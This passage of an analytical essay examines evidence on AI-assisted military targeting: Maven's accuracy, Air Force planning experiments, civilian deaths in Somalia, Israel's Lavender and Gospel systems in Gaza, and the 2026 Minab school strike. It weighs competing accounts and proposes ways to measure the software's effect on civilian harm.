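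These numbers are out of date. Probasco describes a 90-day cycle of development and testing, which would allow about eight rounds of changes between early 2024 and the war with Iran. CSIS says that by all accounts the system has improved dramatically. Critics who apply the 60 per cent figure to the strikes on Iran are misusing it, though supporters have not offered a newer one.

A single percentage would be hard to interpret even if it were recent. "60 per cent" could mean that the software found 60 of every 100 tanks in a set of images, or that 60 of every 100 objects it labelled as tanks were tanks. Missing a tank lets the enemy escape, while labelling another vehicle as a tank can get civilians killed.

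If the figures refer to finding objects, the software could still help analysts even though it finds fewer objects than they do. Analysts would find 84 of 100 tanks. If the software's misses were unrelated to theirs, it would find about 10 of the other 16, bringing the total to about 94. The software would also add false alarms, which someone would have to check.

According to Manson's account of Maven's first months in Somalia, the early models picked up everything in view and judged each frame of video separately, so labels flickered on and off. Analysts found this so distracting that they soon stopped using the models. The Maven team then sent someone who understood the work to help adjust the display, for instance by marking a person with a box instead of a blob that might hide a weapon on the shoulder. Eventually a model spotted someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen, and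 even sceptics on the team began to change their minds. Manson adds that the technology remained "extremely shonky" for years.

Accuracy also changes with place and season. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the models were not adapted to snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and companies retrained them overnight. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed a model getting worse as the weather shifted and worked with its developers to improve it. This supports the case for human oversight, although the soldiers were working closely with engineers in exercises designed to reveal such problems.

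MeriTalk reports that NGA now has formal criteria for evaluating models and has accredited two, including one from its own Maven programme. Accreditation means that a model passed a test, but a commander also needs to know how often it is wrong, and on what terrain. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on autonomous drones. Developers retrained Maven models on images of Chinese ships, and the models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. However, late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting software to many kinds of drone held the work back. Those failures are weak evidence of how Maven performs at a headquarters, where the computers are larger and analysts can check the labels.

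The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer comparison of Maven with human analysts, or any error rate for Iran like the one reported for Israel's Lavender system in Gaza.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has released results from 2025 experiments on a different task, directing air battles. In the series, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams built tools for the crews who do this work.

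The second experiment, in July, tested tools that recommend the best available weapon for a target. Six companies and one Air Force team took part and had only two weeks to develop their tools. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the tools gave recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, with accuracy "on par with human performance". In one case 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, though Henley says a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent.

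Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, about 90 of every 300 would be unusable, and a crew with minutes to decide could not read all 300 to identify them. Most of the extra options are of little use unless the software also ranks them well.

The third experiment, in September, covered whole courses of action, such as how to route a bomber and which aircraft would support it. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met the same standard, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

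This is some of the best evidence for the supporters' case, because the software beat military professionals on quality as well as speed. But the margin is probably inflated. The Air Force compared the best of several tools with typical human performance, and the winner of a contest has usually had some luck. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average crew, or to test the winning tool again on new problems. Air Force training also does not typically cover this scenario, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), so the crews may have been worse at it than at their usual work. Henley doesn't say who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which ones came from machines.

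Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said his team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) in the third experiment. They had apparently been a problem in the second, judging by the headline of TWZ's article on it, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

Neither experiment tested whether a target was correctly identified. The weapon-matching tools started from a target that somebody had already identified, so a plan could be viable even if it meant bombing a clinic wrongly listed as a barracks. DefenseScoop reports that each DASH experiment covers one part of an Air Force model that divides command into 52 choices. Doing well at one of them is weak evidence about the others. The experiments could still matter indirectly, since a planner who saves 18 minutes could use them to check whether the target is still in military use.

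### Somalia before and after Maven

The most direct attempt to link Maven to civilian deaths is Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept. Maven reached Baledogle, an air base used by US special forces in Somalia, in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before that with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts:

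| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, and the larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for about 19.

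That higher rate rests on small numbers, since one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine. Even if the true risk had been the same in both periods, chance would produce a gap this large roughly a quarter of the time. A single strike that kills many civilians can also change the result. The Guardian (2026) found that a more recent American strike, on the Somali town of Jamaame, killed at least 12 civilians, though the US admitted to none. One more strike like that in the earlier period would have raised its rate to 0.57 deaths per strike, above the later period's rate.

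The biggest difficulty is that the rules for strikes changed too. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who commanded US special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for who could be targeted "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. Even without software, any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes and the risk of each one.

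The rules had begun to loosen even earlier. According to The War Horse, in 2016 the Obama administration allowed strikes to protect American and African troops fighting the armed group al-Shabaab, though commanders still had to confirm the target's identity and ensure that bystanders would not be hurt.

Trump loosened the rules about eight months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strikes under strict and loose rules. Airwars dates each incident, so a researcher could make a better comparison by setting strikes from April to December 2017, when the rules were loose and Maven had not arrived, against strikes in 2018. This would remove most of the effect of the rule change, but the numbers would be even smaller.

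It is also unclear how many of the 153 strikes involved Maven. The military keeps secret which ones did, and Manson's account suggests that analysts in Somalia soon dropped the first models, so the comparison may include some months when analysts were not using the software. The number of strikes is uncertain too. Airwars lists strikes that the US has declared alongside ones that a single source alleges, and an entry for February 2025 in its *Civilian Casualties* names both American and Emirati forces as suspects.

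Whether to count deaths per strike or total deaths depends on what caused the extra strikes. If Maven found targets that analysts would have missed, the deaths in those strikes are partly its effect, and dividing by the number of strikes hides them. If the looser rules caused the extra strikes, those deaths shouldn't be attributed to Maven. The Somalia data don't show which explanation is right, so they don't establish that Maven raised the death toll, nor do they support the claim that it lowered it.

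The causal link is clearer in Shabibi's main example, the 2019 attack near Barisha. Most American surveillance was trained on al-Baghdadi's compound, and human observers had missed the vehicle about 300 metres away, so the attack would probably not have happened without Maven. If Barakat's account is true, the software's detection led to two deaths and a maiming, but if the military is right to reject his claim, it may have protected American troops from a threat they had not seen. This single case can't show which outcome is more common.

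### Evidence in the software's favour

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Stanley has said that a person and a machine checking each other can "drastically reduce the errors". The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what the surge in Maven use had produced during the war with Iran.

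Supporters' strongest evidence would be a record of strikes that commanders called off because the software had flagged civilians. Such cases would deserve the same scrutiny as Barisha. Suppose a command reports 40 cancelled strikes. If analysts had already seen the civilians in 25 of them, and the alert was false in 5 more, the software prevented harm in 10. If the command struck 4 of those 10 targets a day later and killed the same people, the number falls to 6. Cancelled strikes are also a selected sample, as accident inquiries are, and a count of them omits strikes in which the software showed no civilians and people died.

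Dismissals should be easy to record, since the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour includes them. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". That is a reason to expect fewer successes than there could be. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the tools are making things better or worse.

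### What a fair comparison would need

A strike in Iraq in February 2024 shows how hard it is to tell from present records whether AI contributed to a civilian death. American aircraft hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that computer vision had helped to identify threats. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A spokesperson first told Airwars there was "no indication" that AI had played any part in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the officer had described. Even confirmation that AI was used would not show that the software had made a mistake, because the missile hit a parked car a few metres from al-Rawi, and the car may have been the right target.

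Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that none had examined the technology used in choosing the target. The first requirement is therefore a log of every nomination, including those that people rejected. The log should record whether a person or the software first proposed the target, what the software recommended, what data it used, who reviewed the nomination, for how long, and what they decided.

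The comparison also has to keep the rules the same. In Somalia, the rules and the software changed within a year of each other. A military could avoid this problem by introducing a new tool at different headquarters on randomly chosen dates, while keeping the same rules of engagement and standards for approving strikes at all of them. Changes in the war would then affect headquarters with and without the tool at about the same time.

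There are reasonable objections both to withholding software that might save lives and to using untested software in real strikes, but armed forces already introduce new tools gradually, and choosing the order by lot adds little risk. A command could also begin with old cases whose facts are now known. New reviewers would decide each case with or without the software, using only the evidence available at the time. Both groups should have the same time per case. A separate test could let commanders set their own pace, to find out whether they use the time saved for checking or for more strikes.

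To establish which decisions were wrong, reviewers who took no part in them could examine a random sample of nominations using later imagery and reports from the ground. They should not know whether software was involved or whether the strike went ahead, since either fact could sway them. The sample has to include rejected nominations, or it would miss cases where people wrongly dismissed a real threat.

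The number of strikes researchers need to review depends on the size of the difference they are trying to detect. If 10 per cent of strikes hit the wrong target without the software and 6 per cent did with it, they would need about 720 strikes from each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise in harmful strikes from one in seven to one in five, as in Somalia, would take nearly 700 strikes in each period, but Airwars had only 64 and 153. The war with Iran involved far more targets, but if nearly all the strikes used Maven, there may be too few without it for a comparison.

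Casualty figures should come from outside the armed force that carried out the strikes. In 2019 the US military admitted that a strike in Somalia the year before had killed two civilians, after first reporting that it had killed none. US Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates in 2025 and has carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). Independent monitors also miss deaths, especially in places that reporters can't reach. But if they count in the same way everywhere and don't know which strikes used AI, the deaths they miss are less likely to bias a comparison between strikes that used AI and strikes that didn't.

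Researchers should report total civilian deaths, civilian deaths per strike, and real threats missed. A military could publish these figures without naming a target or a source. If re-reviewing each strike's file took two hours, 18 analysts could re-review 1,440 strikes in about a month.

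## Reports on AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

The most detailed public accounts of people approving targets that software proposed come from Israel's war in Gaza. Most are from Israeli soldiers who spoke to journalists anonymously, and the Israeli military disputes much of what they said. The war began after Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023 that killed around 1,200 people. By February 2026, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths there, according to *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026). The ministry's total does not separate civilians from fighters or show how many people died in strikes on targets that software proposed.

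### What the three systems do

Human Rights Watch (2024) describes three Israeli tools for choosing and locating targets. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, lists buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender rates people by their suspected links to armed groups. Where's Daddy? signals when a target appears to have arrived at a particular place, such as his home.

A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, reprinted in the NZ Herald, drew on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with these systems. According to the article, Gospel draws on hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging around buried rockets. An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to a "target bank". Aviv Kohavi,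 a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza, whereas the machine generated 100 a day.

Lavender learns the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, then looks for them in everyone else. +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation with its Hebrew-language sister site Local Call, reports that the system gives almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise a person's score, as can changing phones or addresses often.

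In +972's account, a person whose score passed the cut-off became a potential target. An officer confirmed that the target was male, and someone entered his name in a tracking program such as Where's Daddy?, which alerted an officer when the target seemed to be at home. Staff compared the expected civilian deaths with a fixed limit and chose a bomb. The strike usually came at night, with his family in the house. Sometimes it hit the house when he was not there, because nobody had checked in real time.

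The estimates of civilian deaths could be crude as well. A soldier told the Post that his unit estimated how many people were in a district from the number of phones connecting to a nearby mast, then divided that by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the screen showed green and a commander could consider bombing. For example, if 1,000 people normally live in a district and 240 phones connect, the result is 24 per cent. But if half the people still there are children without phones, the true figure is 48 per cent.

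### How many people stand behind each claim

Six Israeli intelligence officers spoke to +972 and Local Call, but few of the claims that later writers repeat come from all six.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four sources |
| Staff accepted its output generally after a sample check found it 90 per cent accurate | "Sources", number not given |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each name | One source, a senior officer called B., about his own work |
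| The army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant | Two sources, one giving each number |
| Aircraft used only unguided bombs on junior militants whom Lavender had marked | Three sources |
| Staff used a lower cut-off on days when targets ran short | B. |

The 37,000 figure is the number of people marked as suspected militants, not the number attacked. B. said it was a peak and that the total changed with the cut-off. At times the definition of a Hamas operative was broad enough to include police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included civil defence workers, which would make the software more likely to pick out civilians with similar phone habits.

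The 10 per cent error rate applies only to the cut-off in use when it was measured. Intelligence staff reportedly checked several hundred names by hand, about two weeks into the war. That sample was big enough, since with 300 names chance alone would put the result out by only 3 or 4 percentage points. But a looser cut-off could have a higher error rate. For example, if 20,000 names passed the original cut-off and 10 per cent were wrong, and a looser one added 17,000 names of which 30 per cent were wrong, the full list would contain 7,100 mistakes, or 19 per cent.

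The check also covered whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, but a clerk on the Hamas payroll might meet that criterion without being a fighter. It is also unclear whether the check covered the mistake B. considered most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. A reviewer who listened only for a male voice would miss nearly all of these mistakes.

The 10 per cent figure comes from witnesses' memory of a sample check that no outsider has seen. The witnesses also didn't compare Lavender with unaided targeting. In earlier wars officers built cases by hand against a few dozen senior militants, and +972 gives no error rate for that work. Two former senior officers told the Post that an internal audit had found an Arabic-language tool less accurate than a human officer. This is the closest thing to a comparison, but it covers only one component of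 the process. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told the newspaper that AI had transformed the pace of targeting, but he didn't think it had transformed the quality.

The witnesses can establish what they did, what their superiors asked of them and how it felt. They had first-hand knowledge, and many incriminated themselves, which is a reason to believe them. But agreement between reports is weaker confirmation than it looks. +972 shared its accounts with The Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the two outlets were reporting the same interviews. The film *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) draws on testimony from 24 soldiers, some of which the directors had already published in +972 and elsewhere. The Post did its own interviews, but its unnamed sources may include some of the same people, and readers have no way to tell.

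The witnesses also disagree about dates. The general approval to use Lavender's lists reportedly came about two weeks into the war, yet an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Another source said everyone Lavender had marked went into the tracking systems a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. People in different operations rooms could easily remember different things, but the order of events is important for explaining why checks became so short.

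### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) says that both tools only help analysts find and compare existing intelligence. Its June 2024 statement, last updated in October 2026, describes Habsora as suggesting which physical objects an analyst should research (IDF, 2024). It calls Lavender a general-purpose database and says that being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target. Under the process it describes, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after weighing the civilian harm expected from that strike. The IDF also says that the tools reduce the risk of error, but gives no figures.

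In its reply to The Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with a private 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, footage of which +972 obtained. In it, the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, but he stressed that people took the final decisions. He did not name Lavender, but three people told the Post that Lavender produced such scores, so the claim that it is merely a database looks incomplete at best.

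In much of the rest of the dispute, the two sides may be describing different things. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that the military is describing what the tools were designed for and how the process should work, while the anonymous officers are describing what happened in the first weeks of a war. The official statement is mostly about what the procedures require and permit, and it does not report how often staff followed them. Both accounts could therefore be true, since a unit can skip checks that the rules require.

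### Whether approvals took seconds

In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. They cite only the Post investigation.

That article supports them in part. Many analysts had to vet recommendations from Gospel and Lavender, which took between three minutes and five hours, so 20 seconds can't have been the norm for every target. But according to two people cited in the article, at the start of the war the military went from requiring two items of human intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction to requiring one. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times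 the only requirement was that the target was male, which is very close to what B. described. Kahn and her co-authors are probably right that "seconds" is wrong as a general description, but the Post gives no reason to think B. was wrong about his own work.

Accounts that focus on the seconds spent on review are compatible with those that focus on confidence levels, because a commander who has accepted a 10 per cent error rate may well conclude that a quick check is enough.

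The pace of the bombing doesn't establish how long reviewers spent on each new name from Lavender. Elliott uses Israeli announcements to show that the air force hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and doubts that perhaps ten military lawyers on duty could have reviewed them properly. Ten lawyers would have had about 17 minutes for each target. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied in a comment that a lawyer doesn't have to see every file, and objected to relying on unnamed sources. These strikes also came before the reported approval of Lavender's lists, and the Post reports that the military drew first on a target bank it had built up over years. Many of the files may therefore have been old ones, which carry their own risks, rather than new names from Lavender.

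B. said he handled dozens of names a day at about 20 seconds each. At that rate, sixty names would take 20 minutes. Unless other duties filled his shift, he had time to read the evidence and skipped it because the procedure required only one check, which he could make by listening to a voice on a phone call.

### Three explanations for the same approvals

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the reported haste to a probable mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. This is plausible, but it helps to consider the three explanations separately because they call for different remedies.

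Officers may have trusted the software too much. B. said that Lavender had "proven itself", and that officers checked it at first and later relied on it. Similarly, people in experiments become less careful after a run of correct advice. B. also trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is the argument supporters make about emotion. Contrary evidence may sometimes have been available, since an analyst could double-click to see the information behind a prediction. An officer who was free to check that information and had time to do so, but approved a strike on a civilian without checking, would be showing automation bias.

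Another explanation is that commanders told officers to accept the output. +972's sources said that the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order, with no duty to look at the raw intelligence. Automation bias is a fault in how someone weighs a machine's advice, so an officer who thinks the software is poor but approves its nominations because he has been told to is not showing it. Israeli personnel in an experiment were already wary of AI recommendations, and training officers to be more sceptical would change very little while the order stood.

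When staff are ordered to defer to the software, their compliance can hide over-trust among their commanders. The commanders over-trusted it if they believed that a 90 per cent accuracy figure from one sample would still hold after staff lowered the cut-off, but not if they knew the error rate would rise and went ahead anyway. A source's remark that the army treated mistakes "statistically" makes the second explanation more likely, but one remark can't show what the commanders knew. The Post found that the daily intelligence reports read by senior commanders did not distinguish algorithmic findings from human ones, so a commander who did not know that a finding came from a machine could not have deferred to it for that reason.

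The third explanation is that commanders accepted more civilian deaths, whether a person or a machine had proposed the target. Mimran told the Post that in 2014 the acceptable figure was one civilian for a high-level militant. After October 2023, according to +972's sources, it was 15 or 20 for a junior one. The limits also rose for senior commanders, whom officers still thought worth verifying by hand, so civilian deaths in those strikes could rise without any error by Lavender. One source said the army authorised killing about 300 civilians to reach a single brigade commander, Ayman Nofal.

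B. described something close to a natural experiment. After the first week, the limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant fell from 15 to five, and attacking became "really difficult" because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was at home. The limit later rose again. The software apparently stayed the same throughout, so whether those families lived depended on the limit.

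An officer called A. gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. If an army bombed 100 such houses, and the supposed militant in ten of them was actually a civilian, the strikes would kill 1,010 civilians. A perfect reviewer who stopped the ten mistaken strikes would save 110 of them, but the other 900 would still die in strikes on correctly identified militants. If the army then bombed ten more houses with real militants in them, another 100 civilians would die, and the reviewer would have saved only ten civilians on balance. This is plausible, because another officer said that when staff called off one strike, they moved straight on to the next target.

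Testimony in *NAZA* supports the same conclusion. One officer told Abraham and Szor that in hundreds of cases he approved the bombing of a home knowing that a family was going about its life inside. The directors conclude that the mass killing of civilians was deliberate. The IDF rejects outright any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, also held people responsible, telling The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because humans had the wrong rules and not because the machines were malfunctioning. But he pointed out that nobody independent had been given access to the systems, so neither he nor any other outsider can rule out a malfunction.

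Ben Daniel argues that political leaders wanted more destruction than the army's procedures could sustain, and that AI made it possible. He cites a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war, at which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had not struck 5,000 targets. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000. Ben Daniel is applying to a real case the argument that software removes a practical limit on how much an army can destroy. But Netanyahu reportedly replied, "I don't care about targets", so he might have pressed for the bombing without a list. Ben Daniel may be right that bombing on this scale could not have happened without AI, but his evidence doesn't prove it.

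### Evidence that would separate them

The Israeli military presumably holds records that could show how much each explanation contributed.

| Explanation | What the orders would say | What the review logs would show |
|---|---|---|
| Officers trusted the software too much | Check every nomination independently | Officers left available evidence unread, and did so more often for software nominations than for human ones |
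| Commanders ordered acceptance | Confirm only that the target is male | Checks shortened when the order arrived, among trusting and sceptical officers alike |
| Commanders accepted more civilian deaths | High limits for every target of a given rank | Expected deaths were similar whether software or an analyst had proposed the target |

The date of the general approval would be especially useful. If officers were already spending less time on each name in the days before it, their growing trust in Lavender was probably part of the cause. A sudden drop on the day itself would suggest that the order was the cause. B.'s account allows for either, because he said that the single check became the protocol after officers had found that Lavender was usually right. Trust may therefore have led to the order, in which case officers who joined later would have been following a rule based on earlier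 officers' trust.

Investigators would also need to know what happened to officers who rejected names. If officers were free to reject names but seldom did, over-trust in the machine becomes a more likely explanation for their approvals. If superiors sent the names back or shouted for more targets, as B. said they did when the list ran short, investigators could learn very little from the approvals about what the officers thought of the machine.

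## The Minab school strike and the AI checks added after it

The mistake behind the strike in Minab, a town in southern Iran, was in a military database years before anyone used Maven to plan the strike, whereas the most disputed lists in Gaza came from software that scored people. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. Staff had just learned that the war had started and were calling parents to fetch their children. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, said the second missile came less than a minute after the first (Airwars, 2026). A Red Crescent doctor said the second missile hit the area where staff had taken pupils for safety.

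Airwars lists 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under, and a UN fact-finding mission gives the same figures. In April the prosecutor in Minab lowered Iran's earlier figure of 168 to 156, including an unborn child. Higher numbers still circulate, such as the 175 that Iran's ambassador to the UN gave in March, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). The lower figures are more credible, partly because an Iranian official had no obvious reason to reduce his own government's count.

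The missiles were Tomahawks, and *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) points out that only the United States fires them in this war. President Trump at first blamed Iran. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, testified that the strike "correlated" with an American attack. His testimony seems to be the closest the US government has come to a public admission, but it doesn't explain how a school became a target.

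### A record that nobody corrected

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, in which a dividing wall appears between 2013 and 2016.

The most detailed account of what went wrong is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, based on information from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Erfan (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. By 2017 the school apparently had its own walls and entrances, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. American databases still listed the site as military. The officials also blamed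 outdated satellite imagery, but Erfan gives dates only for the changes at the school, not for the images the planners used.

One analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, so the correction never reached the people who needed it. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the Pentagon kept revalidating the school as a military target after that. However, an official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that once a building is in the database, staff may not review it again until someone considers a strike.

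Both statements could be true if "revalidating" meant confirming that the entry existed and fitted the commander's aims, without looking at the building again. In that case several approvals would have rested on a single old observation, so their errors would have been correlated.

Iran's navy was also a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon intelligence service that supplied the information. The New York Times (2026) reported that the agency had concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. An old entry is more likely to go uncorrected when few analysts care about the base.

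### What Maven contributed

According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg's sources said that Maven included the site among those it recommended for attack on the war's first day. The official quoted by Reader Supported News says planners use Maven to generate target lists from the existing database, sometimes with the help of Claude, Anthropic's language model. They can then reorder a list by criteria such as distance or the probability of destroying the target. This is a more modest role than analysing the building and classifying it as military, which "recommended" could suggest.

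Reports differ on Claude's role. The Decoder repeats an earlier claim that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Both may describe the same work if the suggestions came from files that people had already prepared.

Maven seems to have ranked an incorrect entry that people had written; it probably didn't find the school or mislabel it. The ranking still mattered because it turned an old record into a proposed strike. Neither distance nor the probability of destruction indicates whether a building is still military. If planners had sorted the list by how recently someone had confirmed each target's use, the school would presumably have been near the bottom.

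### An old target and a late deadline

Which side of the wider dispute this case supports depends on whether staff prepared the target in advance or chose it under pressure. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the compound "would have been" a deliberate target. Former officials told him that it probably came from a list Central Command had built over decades, with military lawyers scrutinising the work, and that people would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. His sources were partly reasoning from normal practice, so their account doesn't prove what happened. But later reports are consistent with it, and Kaine's letter also refers to "preselected lists".

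The final preparation was rushed. According to Erfan, an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February. American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. CNN reported in July that senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Consortium News, 2026), which retells CNN's story, attributes this to three sources. Two of them said the commanders went ahead out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the lists.

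Suppose analysts need half an hour to re-vet a target by finding a recent image and searching the internet. A thousand targets would take 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for fifty analysts. The full list reportedly ran into the thousands, so the delay might have been several days. The real figure could be higher, but the school was at a fixed location, its file had been wrong for about nine years, and the United States was choosing when to start the war.

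The case is therefore a poor example of the situation supporters of the software usually describe, in which a tired person under threat must decide in minutes. Nobody who handled the school's file needed to fear an attack from the school. Minab better supports another of their arguments, that evidence which would clear a target often goes unread because there is too much of it. Critics can point out that the military already had software that saved hours on each list, and used the time to strike more targets instead of checking them. The critics' point is stronger, since the same command could have used the time saved by better software to strike more targets too.

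### Whether people relied too much on the software

The Pentagon has published nothing that blames AI for the strike. Officials who worked on its review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI contributed, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. Erfan's headline, which says the Pentagon blames AI, therefore goes too far, and so does Albergotti's, which says humans are to blame and AI is not. Albergotti's sources spoke within three weeks of the strike, when the inquiry had barely begun.

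Bloomberg reported that some Central Command staff had too much confidence in Maven's recommendations, and that some expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, which it did not do. If the second claim is right, those staff made an omission error, which none of the experiments with soldiers tested. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Users thus seem to have relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not think it was providing.

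CNN's story is hard to reconcile with this one. If the databases warned that the intelligence was out of date and commanders bypassed the warnings, then a lack of warnings did not mislead them. Senior officers may have seen a general notice about old files, while staff below them saw no warning beside the entry for Minab. Some sources may also have been protecting themselves, since an officer who ignored a warning has reason to blame the software, and Palantir has reason to blame the data. Without a record of what each person saw on screen, outsiders cannot tell how much each account explains.

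The evidence for stale data is much firmer. The images show when the site changed, several news organisations reported the outdated record, and the later failures would not have put the school on a target list if the database had been correct. But a database that covers thousands of buildings will always contain some outdated entries, which is why commands review targets before striking them. Stale data alone therefore doesn't explain why nobody removed the school from the list.

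Part of the explanation is that Hegseth dismantled most of the Pentagon units that specialised in preventing and tracking civilian harm. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, cites a report by The Intercept that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. Central Command's team went from ten to one. According to Bloomberg's sources, no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

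At half an hour per target, ten specialists working ten-hour days could have looked at 1,000 targets in five days, while one would have needed fifty. They might not have looked at every target or recognised the school, but the building stood beside a base and had its own entrance and a painted playground, which is exactly what such a team ought to find. The cuts removed people who might have caught the error. But the cuts began in 2025 and the record had been wrong since about 2017, so they cannot explain why a fully staffed system had already missed it for years.

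Staff cuts could also have contributed to over-reliance. A command that has lost nine of its ten specialists and has to finish its lists in days will rely on the tools it still has. Training the remaining staff to distrust Maven would not have given them time to look at the building.

### Who made the final decision

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said on 23 October that he believed AI had helped with targeting at Minab but that a person made the final decision. EconoTimes notes that this was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. He is probably right, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise. But his remark is consistent with the claim of over-reliance, which is that a person relied too much on the software.

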